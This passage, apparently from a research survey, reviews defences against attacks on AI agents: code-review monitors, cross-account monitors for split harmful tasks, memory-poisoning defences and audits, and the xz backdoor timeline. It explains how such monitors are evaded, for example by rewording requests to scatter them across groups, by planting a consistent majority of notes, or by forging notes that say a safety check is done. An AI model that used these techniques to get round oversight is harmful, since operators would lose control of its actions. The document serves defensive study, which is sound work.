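In more than a third of their misses in the long series, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol had never displayed a line that the attacker had changed. Software could catch this without understanding the code, by recording which changed lines the reviewer has opened and sending the reviewer back to the ones it skipped. Opus 4.8 more often read the altered change and approved it anyway, so requiring it to read every changed line would help it less.

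Writing new tests was most strongly associated with catching the attack, while running the project's existing tests was more common in reviews that missed it. In one case, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of a library's tests and about 800,000 automatically generated inputs, found no errors, and approved the series without opening the altered changes individually. Existing tests check only what the project's programmers thought to check, and an attacker can make sure the altered code passes them. The association with new tests doesn't prove that writing them helps reviewers catch attacks, because a reviewer that already suspects a piece of code is more likely to write a test for it.

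The models also failed in different ways. When the two Claude reviewers missed an attack, they approved the code unchanged in more than 80% of cases. In 79% of its misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the code but repaired the wrong part. Counting rejections alone would therefore have overstated its performance, as with CodeRabbit.

Combining reviewers helped because they missed different attacks. Only 28 of the 1,088 attacks got past all three, and GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed. Pairing Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8, which is from the same company, offered less protection on imitation fixes because the two missed mostly the same attacks. For such changes, Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the submission with the original fix and its test. When the original fix added a test, Sonnet 5 missed 34% of the attacks that left the test out, compared with 5% of those that kept it intact.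 The researchers did not try any of these defences as a deliberate policy.

Results also varied with the software. In a separate test on browser engines, GPT-6-Sol missed 12 of 17 attacks hidden in a series of changes to V8, and Sonnet 5 missed eight. On SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox, GPT-6-Sol missed four of 15 and Sonnet 5 missed two.

### False alarms

A second reviewer or a stricter first one will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Neither *PRWeaver* nor *CyberDual* reports how often its reviewers objected to harmless changes.

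Steinberg and Gal told reviewers to look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and to name a specific type of weakness when rejecting a change. The share of attacks that Gemma-4-E4B missed fell from 60% to 12%, and the four larger models tested with this instruction also improved. With the same instruction, Gemma flagged 4.6% of 608 real pull requests. At that rate, a project that received 1,000 harmless pull requests a year would have to investigate about 46 false alarms. Steinberg and Gal had selected their attacks using reviewers with ordinary instructions, so an attacker who prepared for the stricter instruction might do better. In the memory experiments, an attack adapted to a protective instruction undid most of the instruction's benefit.

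Chen, Wang and colleagues tested their own reviewer on 50 harmless changes, and it wrongly blocked four or five, depending on the model. The 50 changes were corrected versions of flawed ones, so they were probably harder to clear than ordinary changes.

Two specialised security tools had opposite effects on detection. On the 265 real changes, Yang, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points at about ten times the typical cost. It found six flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary review, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings, which a programmer would have had to read through to find the missed flaw.

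## Tests of monitors that compare items with one another

*Cross-item monitoring* means checking an item together with other items, sessions or accounts. The reviewers in the code experiments always knew which project they were checking, so the related changes were in one place. A company that runs an AI model for thousands of customers doesn't know in advance which requests are related. If someone splits one task across several accounts, a monitor has to find the pieces among many unrelated requests before it can judge them together.

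In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), the attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic later recognised the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues tried to do this automatically, while the requests were still arriving.

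### Adding up weak signals across accounts

Their monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A small language model reads the request together with the conversation so far and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1. A standard monitor does only this.
2. Another program turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares this list with the average of each existing group of requests, whichever accounts those came from. The request joins the most similar group, or starts a new one if no group is similar enough.
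3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the highest scores in that record.
4. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the earlier requests were at least somewhat suspicious, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious ones in the group, and allows or refuses it. The same happens if the new request scored fairly high by itself.

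Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standard monitor refuses any request that scores 0.8 or higher, and the new monitor does the second reading when a group's three highest scores add up to 1.5 or more. Requests from three accounts that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 would all get past the standard monitor. Their scores add up to 1.6, so the third request would trigger the new monitor's reading of all three. Nobody has to list the dangerous combinations in advance, as the financial firm did with its competing clients.

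The groups also reduce the amount of computation. There are too many pairs of conversations to compare them all, so this monitor compares a new request only with the group averages. Few requests need the second reading, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic. They split harmful tasks across accounts and hid them among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants, using either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They drew 50 tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. Both this monitor and the standard one used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference in results comes from the grouping and the second reading. A task counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so even the standard monitor had many chances to catch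 each task.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The grouping monitor did better in each comparison and also caught campaigns earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the researchers' measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

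### False alarms as traffic grows

One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would have produced about 400 false flags. Even if the monitor had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, about 60% of its flags would have been false. At the setting that caught 85% of campaigns, it would have raised about 1,170 false flags, while the standard monitor would have raised about 2,450 to catch as many campaigns.

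In general, if there are $h$ harmless conversations for each harmful one and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the monitor raises

$$h \times f$$

false flags per harmful conversation. For the test this is $100 \times 0.0147 = 1.47$. If only one conversation in about 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would raise 147 false flags for each harmful conversation. To get back to 1.47, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.015%. Banks that look for split payments face the same arithmetic.

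The harm from a false flag depends on what happens to the flagged request. In this test, flagged requests were refused, so each false flag would have interrupted somebody's ordinary work. A company could send flagged requests to human reviewers instead, but then the requests would either wait for an answer or go through before anyone had read them.

Brown and colleagues report that the grouping monitor's advantage over a standard monitor narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. The table shows the grouping monitor getting worse with more traffic, but it doesn't directly show the gap narrowing, because it compares the monitors at different false-alarm rates for the two amounts of traffic. With 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the grouping monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns while refusing about 3% of harmless conversations. With 100, it had to refuse 4.3% to catch 85%.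 More traffic probably means more harmless requests that resemble the pieces of an attack. These join the same group, raise its total, and can displace harmful requests from the few that the language model reads. Similarly, genuine changes hid attacks when code reviewers read everything in one view. A large AI service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the figures for 100 are likely to be optimistic.

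Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found two weaknesses. Differences in wording could scatter related requests over neighbouring groups, which delayed the second reading. Any monitor that compares items only within groups has this problem, and the final version reduces it by checking several nearby groups for each request. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a group's record for too long and cause false alarms, so the final version passes on only the few most suspicious ones.

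In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught people who tried to get the model to do a forbidden task within a single conversation, because they kept trying variants of the same approach from different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the rate rose at first and then levelled off after about 8,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task.

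### From requests to stored writes

This monitor checks requests to a model, whereas a compositional attack on a store consists of writes. The same four steps could be applied to notes, facts or pull requests, and a store is easier to monitor in some ways. A customer expects an answer within seconds, but a note or a code change can usually wait, so a defender could have a language model read many more groups. The earlier pieces also remain in the store, so the monitor can examine them again.

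The scoring carries over less well to writes, because adding up weak signals works only if each piece gives off a weak signal. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor helps when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence. In the supplier example, a reviewer could reasonably give both changes a score of zero, so their total would also be zero. The monitor also needs several suspicious items in a group before it examines the group more closely, while the median attack in *PRWeaver* had only three pieces. A monitor for writes would probably have to pick groups for the second reading by what they affect, such as payments or logins, as well as by how suspicious they look.

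A group that keeps only its most suspicious recent items works for a campaign that lasts a few hours, but writes can be months apart, so the first piece of an attack may be gone from the record before the second arrives.

In *MemShield*, a defence for agent memory, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks are detectable from metadata, meaning details about an entry other than its text. Part of their defence examines the metadata of entries as a batch at retrieval. This could expose an attack whose entries each look harmless, for example if they came from related accounts within a short time. It would be less useful against one trusted account that made two changes six months apart.

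### Monitors that follow one conversation

A simpler design follows a single conversation and judges each new message together with everything before it. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A decomposition attack splits a harmful request into requests that look harmless. The same researchers built a collection of these attacks, which Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi describe and reuse in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). The collection breaks harmful tasks for AI agents into harmless-looking steps, which people checked. Mixing in random harmless steps made the attacks harder to recognise.

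A sequential monitor doesn't have to search for related items, because it only compares items within one conversation. For the same reason, it can't catch a task split across accounts. Its record also ends with the conversation, but a note planted in an agent's memory carries over into the next one.

Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task across several pull requests. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed it, and the only monitor that caught it tracked suspicion as it accumulated.

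Pramod and colleagues also measure when a monitor raises the alarm, which most earlier tests ignored. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts. For each harmful one, they mark a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to 68. A flag on message 1 would have stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag on message 71 would have come too late.

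The harmful tasks in the split-request part of the benchmark have between three and thirteen steps, with a median of seven. In a harder version, the researchers inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between steps. They also made 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through, to check whether monitors react to the agent's actions or only to the requests it receives. A second part of the benchmark covers prompt injection.

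They tested 17 monitor set-ups and scored each one by AUC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injection. The monitors were much better at detecting harm somewhere in a transcript than at identifying when it occurred. On split requests, all of them did poorly at raising the alarm within the harm window, even though that window was typically ten messages long, compared with two for prompt injection.

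The benchmark allows a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, Brown and colleagues' 27,200 harmless conversations would produce 2,720 false flags, almost seven times as many as their monitor raised. The benchmark's transcripts are also partly artificial, since a language model wrote the agent's replies to prepared requests and simulated the tools' results.

The timing problem may be less severe for writes. Under the leave-one-out test, a store becomes harmful when the last piece arrives, so the equivalent window would run from that write until somebody relies on the combination. In a codebase, this could be the weeks before the next release. An alarm days after the last write might still be in time, whereas an alarm that late would be useless in a live conversation.

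### Comparing what memories lead to

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare stored notes directly, at the moment when an agent retrieves them. Their defence takes each retrieved note $m_i$ separately and has the agent's language model explain what that note implies for the current request. It reduces each explanation to a chain of linked things, $\rho_i$, and measures how far that chain differs from the others. The agent then uses only the notes in the set

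$$\{\, m_i : S(\rho_i, P) \leq \tau \,\},$$

where $P$ is the collection of all the chains, $S$ measures how far one chain departs from the rest, and $\tau$ is the largest departure allowed.

In the hotel example, three genuine notes might lead to the Station Hotel and a planted one to the Grand. The planted note's chain differs from the other three, so the agent ignores that note. A-MemGuard also saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". If the agent later forms a plan that resembles a saved lesson, it has to reconsider it.

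A-MemGuard suits dormant attacks because it examines a note in the situation where the note is used. It suits compositional attacks less well, because it compares what each note leads to separately and doesn't work out what the notes lead to together. Neither of the two planted notes about partner hotels gives the assistant a clear reason by itself to abandon the Station Hotel, so the chain of reasoning from either note may not stand out.

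Wei and colleagues tested the defence with GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model, using two search methods. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as ranges across the combinations of model and search method.

| Test | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Health-records agent, success at the retrieval stage | 100 | 0 to 2 |
| Health-records agent, success of the whole attack | 100 | 6 to 36 |
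| Question-answering agent, success of the whole attack | 28 to 54 | 18 to 43 |
| Notes planted through ordinary-looking queries | 66 to 67 | 23 to 26 |

Their headline figure, a cut of over 95%, matches the first row. For the whole attack, the cut was between 64% and 94% on health records and between 11% and 36% on question answering. On harmless health-records tasks, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points in two of the four combinations and barely changed in the other two. On harmless questions, accuracy rose in three of the four combinations.

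The defence worked better when the health-records agent retrieved more notes. With eight notes instead of two, the success rate of the whole attack fell from 42% to 4%, presumably because more genuine notes give a clearer consensus. In *MemPoison*, by contrast, retrieving more notes helped compositional attacks by bringing their pieces together. A defender who raises the number to protect against isolated bad notes may therefore make the agent more vulnerable to notes that work together.

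Later tests of A-MemGuard found many false alarms. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that it blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents and missed half of the planted ones. With only ten legitimate documents, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 50% to 94%, but even the lower figure would make the defence unusable for an agent that depends on such documents. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that A-MemGuard flagged a harmless note 41% to 48% of the times an agent retrieved one. At 45%, an agent that retrieved four harmless notes would lose almost two on average.

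Wei and colleagues expected harmless notes to agree. In their analysis, chains of reasoning from harmless and malicious records overlapped by less than 1%. But harmless notes can differ for good reasons. One may describe an exception, another may concern a different part of the request, and a third may be newer. If the user really switches to the Grand, the first note about it will contradict every older one, and a check for consensus will tend to reject it.

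*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller downside but also a much smaller benefit. It adapts A-MemGuard to a benchmark of five ways to corrupt how an agent forms memories. In some of them, every experience is genuine, and the harm comes from which experiences the agent keeps or the order in which it combines them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.8% to 50.6%. Most of that drop came from attacks that manipulate the order, whose success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. Attacks that manipulate which experiences the agent keeps succeeded slightly more often with the defence (69.9%) than without it (68.9%).

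In the same test, A-MemGuard caused errors on only 2.4% of questions when the memory was clean. This is consistent with the high false-alarm rates in the other two tests, because those tests counted rejected notes, while Pan and colleagues counted wrong answers. Pan and colleagues also used only questions that the agent could answer correctly without memory, so rejecting a harmless note would often have done no damage. Rejections would do more harm to an assistant that relies on its notes for facts such as which hotel the user prefers.

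### When the bad entries are the majority

Comparing memory entries with one another shows which ones disagree with the rest, but not which are correct. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of an agent's memory is planted. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that A-MemGuard works against a few bad entries but fails once an attacker has added enough consistent ones to become the consensus.

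A simple majority vote shows why. Suppose an agent retrieves five notes, and each is planted with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that the planted notes form a majority is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} q^j (1-q)^{5-j}.$$

The table compares this with the same calculation for nine notes.

| Chance that a retrieved note is planted | Planted majority among five | Planted majority among nine |
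|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% |

Retrieving more notes makes the vote more reliable below 50%, but makes the wrong result more likely above it. The exact numbers won't apply to A-MemGuard, because it measures divergence instead of counting votes and planted notes aren't retrieved at random. But it has the same weakness, because once most of the chains lead to the Grand, the one that leads to the Station Hotel is the outlier.

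The assumption that most of the memory is genuine also offers limited protection, because A-MemGuard compares only the notes that the agent retrieves. A memory with thousands of genuine notes may contain just two or three about hotels in Leeds, so a few planted notes could outnumber them. A-MemGuard would then reject the genuine note and save its reasoning as a mistake to avoid. That saved lesson could lead the agent to reject the right answer even after someone had deleted some of the planted notes.

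A check could count independent sources instead of notes, so that five notes from the same web page would count as one. This requires a reliable record of where every note came from, including notes that the agent has rewritten or merged. It also requires some way to tell when several accounts or websites belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having their monitor group requests by content.

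## Tests of tracing, auditing and repair after the fact

A record of where each note came from helps only if someone has kept it from the start. A *retrospective audit* re-examines stored items after the system has accepted them. With good records, it has a large advantage over the earlier checks because the investigator usually knows what harm to explain. Suppose the travel assistant has 10,000 notes and has just booked the Grand against the user's wishes. Those notes form about 50 million pairs, but if a log lists the five notes that the assistant retrieved for the booking, the investigator has only ten pairs to compare.

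### Records to keep in advance

An investigator needs to know what the agent wrote to memory, where each entry came from, what the agent retrieved for each request, and what it then did. Many systems do not record where entries came from. Ahad and colleagues point out that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, by default do not label stored documents with their origin.

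Labels can also disappear. FIDES, a defence that tracks how far an agent can trust its data, keeps its labels only for the current session. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on 110 attacks that crossed from one session to the next, it lost the label in 101, all of which succeeded. Their own defence, which stores the label in the database with the document, blocked 107 of the 110. But it loses track of the document's origin if the agent summarises a labelled document and saves the summary as its own work.

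*MemLineage* carries the origin through such summaries. Each entry has its writer's signature and a list of "parents", the entries that the agent had in front of it when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the result. Trust levels run from 0, for the user's own words, to 3, for material from outside. A new note $c$ gets the level

$$t(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} t(p),$$

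where $p$ is a parent, $w(p,c)$ is its weight and $\tau$ is a threshold. The note therefore takes the riskiest level among the parents that influenced it enough.

For example, the assistant might write a summary that combines a web page about partner hotels (level 3) with the user's travel dates (level 0). If the page's weight is above the threshold, the summary gets level 3, and so do later notes that draw strongly on it. The assistant can still use these notes to answer questions, but a separate check either refuses payments and other sensitive actions based on them or asks the user first.

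If notes inherit the trust level of their sources, a note that combines harmless-looking pieces from two web pages gets the pages' low trust. This can stop a compositional attack even if no one recognises the combination. Like other checks on provenance, the method doesn't help when trusted people supply the pieces.

*MemLineage* also keeps a log that nobody can edit without detection. Deleting a note adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original entry's fingerprint in place. The fingerprint proves that the note existed but doesn't contain its text, so an investigator needs a separate copy to read it.

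The weights are the weak point. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent retrieved, which preserves the warning but also applies it to notes that the outside material barely affected. A second language model can estimate the influence instead, but its estimates may fall with each summary. If they start at 0.9 and drop by 30% each time, the first five are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the first four summaries keep the warning and the fifth loses it. By default, *MemLineage* trusts a note with no strong parent, so it would treat the fourth summary as untrusted and the fifth as fully trusted.

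A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on notes without a recorded parent. It would also have blocked one of four harmless test cases, the one where the agent acted on a reminder the user had saved directly.

Most of the evidence for *MemLineage* comes from scripted tests, in which the researchers fixed the agent's behaviour in advance. A signature check alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and *MemLineage* stopped all three. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the harmful action occurred in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with *MemLineage*. With GPT-5.4 mini, it occurred in 2 of 10 and none of 10. There were too few runs to give a reliable success rate.

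### A signature does not make a note true

A valid signature shows who wrote an entry, but the entry may still be false. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, tested this with an attacker who controls a plug-in permitted to write to memory. The plug-in adds notes implying that the agent has already done a required safety check, so the agent skips it. A defence that verified signatures accepted the notes, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o, about as often as with no defence.

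Rahman and Kim propose a second log that records the safety checks the agent has actually carried out. Only the agent's own trusted code can write to it. If a note suggests that a check is already done, the agent may skip it only if the log also records that check. The method blocked every attack on three models and never stopped the agent from skipping a check it had really done. Repeating every check would have been just as safe, but the agent would have redone all the work that a correct memory saves.

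Such a log gives an investigator evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect memory. It can show whether the agent confirmed a booking with the user, but not whether the Grand is the only partner hotel in Leeds. *MemLineage*'s labels also can't show whether that claim is true, though they can trace it to a web page. The log protects only the decisions that someone has connected to it, and an old check may no longer be valid.

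### Memory faults that look like model faults

Even after noticing harm, an operator may investigate the wrong part of the system. Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose agents write reports for its board. Someone has added a document that reads like company policy to the agents' shared memory, and the document leads the agents to include customer numbers that data-protection rules forbid. The company assumes the model is at fault and retrains it, but the problem returns because the document is still in memory.

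Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap. They tested three published methods for diagnosing agent failures from logs on 64 failures caused by such documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every cause as ambiguous. None of the methods would have helped the company much. The paper's abstract mentions only the first result, which makes the error sound more consistent than it was.

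They also prove that any series of logs from an agent with a planted entry could have come from a faulty model with a clean memory. The proof covers only what an auditor can infer from watching the model. An auditor might still be able to distinguish the two cases by experiment, such as by running the same model again without the suspect entry.

Their own test removes entries one at a time, starting with those that the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the harm disappears. It found the responsible entry in 21 of the 24 attacks whose harm the researchers could reproduce, and flagged no entry in 14 harmless cases. With so few harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 20%. Deleting the planted entry would not have repaired the systems in the three misses, because the model kept including patient identifiers after the entry was gone. It inferred them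 from clinical vocabulary in its accumulated earlier output.

Better records might often have made the experiment unnecessary. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. An investigator who had that reasoning and a record of who uploaded the document could have asked the compliance office whether the policy was genuine.

The opposite mistake is to blame the memory when the fault is in the model. This could happen with the dishonest model provider described earlier, because removing the notes that contain the hidden markers would stop the harm.

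### Finding the notes responsible

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine this kind of removal test with a search for notes that don't fit the rest of the memory. Their audit has four steps:

1. Collect harmful events. Each consists of a request, the harmful answer or action, and the notes that the agent retrieved.
2. Replay each event without one of the retrieved notes, and measure how much the harm falls. Do this for every retrieved note and add up its scores over all events.
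3. Compare notes across the whole memory, and give each one an oddity score that rises when it contradicts notes on similar subjects.
4. Combine the two scores, with 60% of the weight on the replays, and delete the highest-ranked notes.

The second step resembles *MemPoison*'s removal measure, except that the auditor doesn't know which notes an attacker planted. The auditor deletes nothing until it has examined every event, so that one deletion can't distort the scores of the remaining notes.

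The researchers tested the audit on two agents, using an attack that plants records through ordinary requests to the agent. One agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the other shopped online and could be led to buy the attacker's chosen product. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, before the audit and after deletions based on different evidence. Every method deleted the same number of notes.

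| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Replay only | Oddity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70 | 74 | 32 | 46 | 0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50 | 49 | 34 | 32 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 70 | 28 | 49 | 10 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83 | 87 | 48 | 47 | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80 | 82 | 46 | 45 | 0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 78 | 46 | 50 | 0 |

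(The paper gives both 10% and 0% for DeepSeek-V3 on questions with the same share of planted records.)

The combined method worked far better than either kind of evidence alone, but its results depended on how the two were weighted. With 40% or 80% of the weight on the replays instead of 60%, the attack still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't know which weight to choose.

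The tests also made harm easy to recognise, because the scoring program already had the wrong answers or the product that the attack was aiming for. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't begin until someone notices harm, and that a poor harm detector may lead it to the wrong notes. A user would probably notice a booking at the wrong hotel, but might never notice slightly biased advice.

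Replay should suit attacks that pass the leave-one-out test, because removing any piece stops the harm and every piece gets a high score. Tan and colleagues didn't test such attacks. The oddity score would probably help less, since the pieces needn't contradict anything. Replay may also give genuine notes high scores. If the assistant chose the Grand partly because of a true note that the user's employer pays for hotels, removing that note might change the booking too. An auditor would need to know where each note came from to decide which ones to delete.

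Spare pieces are harder to find, since removing one note at a time gives each of them a score of zero. The auditor could instead remove notes in groups. Five retrieved notes form only 31 possible groups, so trying them all would be practical. But the auditor would have to use the logged set of notes, because a fresh search of the memory might replace a removed note with another copy.

Tan and colleagues found that the audit became sharply less effective as the share of planted records grew. When planted records made up 20% of the question-answering agent's memory, the audit still worked. At 25%, the attack succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit, and at 50% it succeeded at least 90% of the time. For the shopping agent, the audit stopped every attack when 15% of the records were planted, but at 24% the attack still succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. At these higher shares, the planted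 records support one another, so they no longer look odd and removing one has little effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory in such cases. If the first piece arrived months ago, that could mean discarding months of useful notes.

### Repairing a memory without losing good notes

Deleting the whole memory would remove any attack, so a test of repair also has to count the harmless entries that remain. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows 310 cases from the arrival of harmful content to its later use and removal. It runs each case on 24 configurations, which combine two agents, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

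In one example, an attacker puts payment instructions for a supplier in a document and states that they are valid until June 30. The agent saves the instructions but leaves out the date. In July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The expiry date appears only in the original document, so a reviewer who read just the saved note would miss it.

Each case begins with an ordinary task that exposes the agent to the harmful content. If the content enters the agent's memory, the researchers make two copies of that memory. With one copy, the agent does a later task in which the content could cause harm. With the other, the researchers give the agent a general instruction to repair its memory but don't tell it which entry is bad.

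The harmful content persisted in memory in 84.2% of all cases. Agents recalled it in 76.1%, it influenced them in 53.7%, and the full attack succeeded in 50.3%. Most of the drop from persistence to success came from cases where agents recalled the content but didn't act on it.

Repair succeeded in 56.1% of the cases in which the harmful content had persisted. Agents removed or neutralised that content in 86.3% of these cases, but all the required good memories survived in only 62.5%. About 30% of repairs therefore removed the threat but damaged something useful, so a test that measured only removal would have substantially overstated the agents' success at repair.

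The table averages the attack and repair rates over the three models, in percent. "Built-in" means the agent's own memory files.

| Memory system | Attack succeeded, OpenClaw | Attack succeeded, Hermes | Repair succeeded, OpenClaw | Repair succeeded, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 52 | 53 | 68 | 45 |
| Mem0 | 44 | 57 | 62 | 51 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43 | 55 | 60 | 41 |
| A-MEM | 50 | 48 | 90 | 31 |

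Repair rates varied much more than attack rates. A-MEM had the best average repair rate when used with OpenClaw and the worst when used with Hermes. Repair rates for individual configurations ranged from 21% to 93%. An operator who wants a memory system that is easy to repair therefore needs to test it with the agent that will use it.

Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, so small differences mean little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the tested models, judged most of the results, and its verdicts matched those of two human reviewers about 91% of the time. Each case follows one harmful rule, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents could repair a memory in which several acceptable notes cause harm together.

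### Weakening notes instead of deleting them

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a repair method called DREAM that doesn't require anyone to notice harm first. It lowers the rank of suspicious notes in the agent's searches, so no note is deleted if the suspicion is mistaken.

DREAM slightly disturbs the list of numbers that represents each note and measures how the note responds. Notes with unusually low scores gain suspicion, and their weight in searches shrinks. With $w_t$ for the current weight, the next one is

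$$w_{t+1} = w_t\, e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0 (1 + ks)(1 - c),$$

where $s$ is the note's suspicion and $c$ its record of usefulness, both between 0 and 1. The constants $\lambda_0$ and $k$ set the speed. With the best settings for one of the tested agents ($\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$), a note with a suspicion of 0.5 and no record of usefulness would keep only 9% of its weight after one round. Stable, useful notes regain weight instead.

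On a health-records agent running GPT-5.4 mini, DREAM cut the success rate of a planting attack, also used by Tan and colleagues, from 91% to 2%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 70% to 77%. On a question-answering agent, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 12%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 56.1% repair rate in *MemSecBench*, which used other attacks and counted a repair as a failure if any required good memory was lost. An agent could lose some useful notes without a visible drop in average accuracy.

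Liu and colleagues assume that only a small share of the memory is malicious, although when they planted up to 64 records, DREAM still had the lowest attack rates of the defences they compared. Its suspicion score combines three measurements, but the third is a function of the first alone. None of the three captures what two notes imply together, so DREAM would probably miss the pieces of a compositional attack if each piece had an ordinary position in the memory.

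### Guidance for operators

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten risks for AI agents, as ASI06. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) identifies the central problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward, because the retained context that makes the agent useful also makes it vulnerable.

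*OWASP ASI06*, a page from the agent security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends checking content when the agent writes it, separating the memories of different users and customers, scoring entries by provenance, letting unverified entries fade, and having a person review high-risk uses of memory. Fading could remove an early piece of a slow attack before the last one arrives, but it would also remove genuine notes that nobody had verified. Human review is most useful if the reviewer can see every note behind the proposed action and where each one came from. The list doesn't mention logging which notes the agent retrieves, although an auditor needs that log to replay a harmful event accurately.

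## Case reports of slow compromises

Most of the repair experiments began with a known harm. In a real compromise, someone has to notice the harm first, and case reports describe how that happened. They also show whether real attackers combine harmless writes, plant one dormant write, or build up a harmless record before a single harmful write. The facts about each case that matter for detection are its pattern, the checks its steps passed, how long it lasted and what exposed it.

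### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of much of the project and added a backdoor, a hidden way to take over other people's servers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the sequence of events.

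Tan's first patch, on October 29, 2021, only added a file of editor settings. More small patches followed, which still look harmless, and Collin began merging them in February 2022. That April, someone called Jigar Kumar started complaining that one of Tan's patches was still waiting. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether a related version of the software still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, and Ens then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By June 29, Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer". Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

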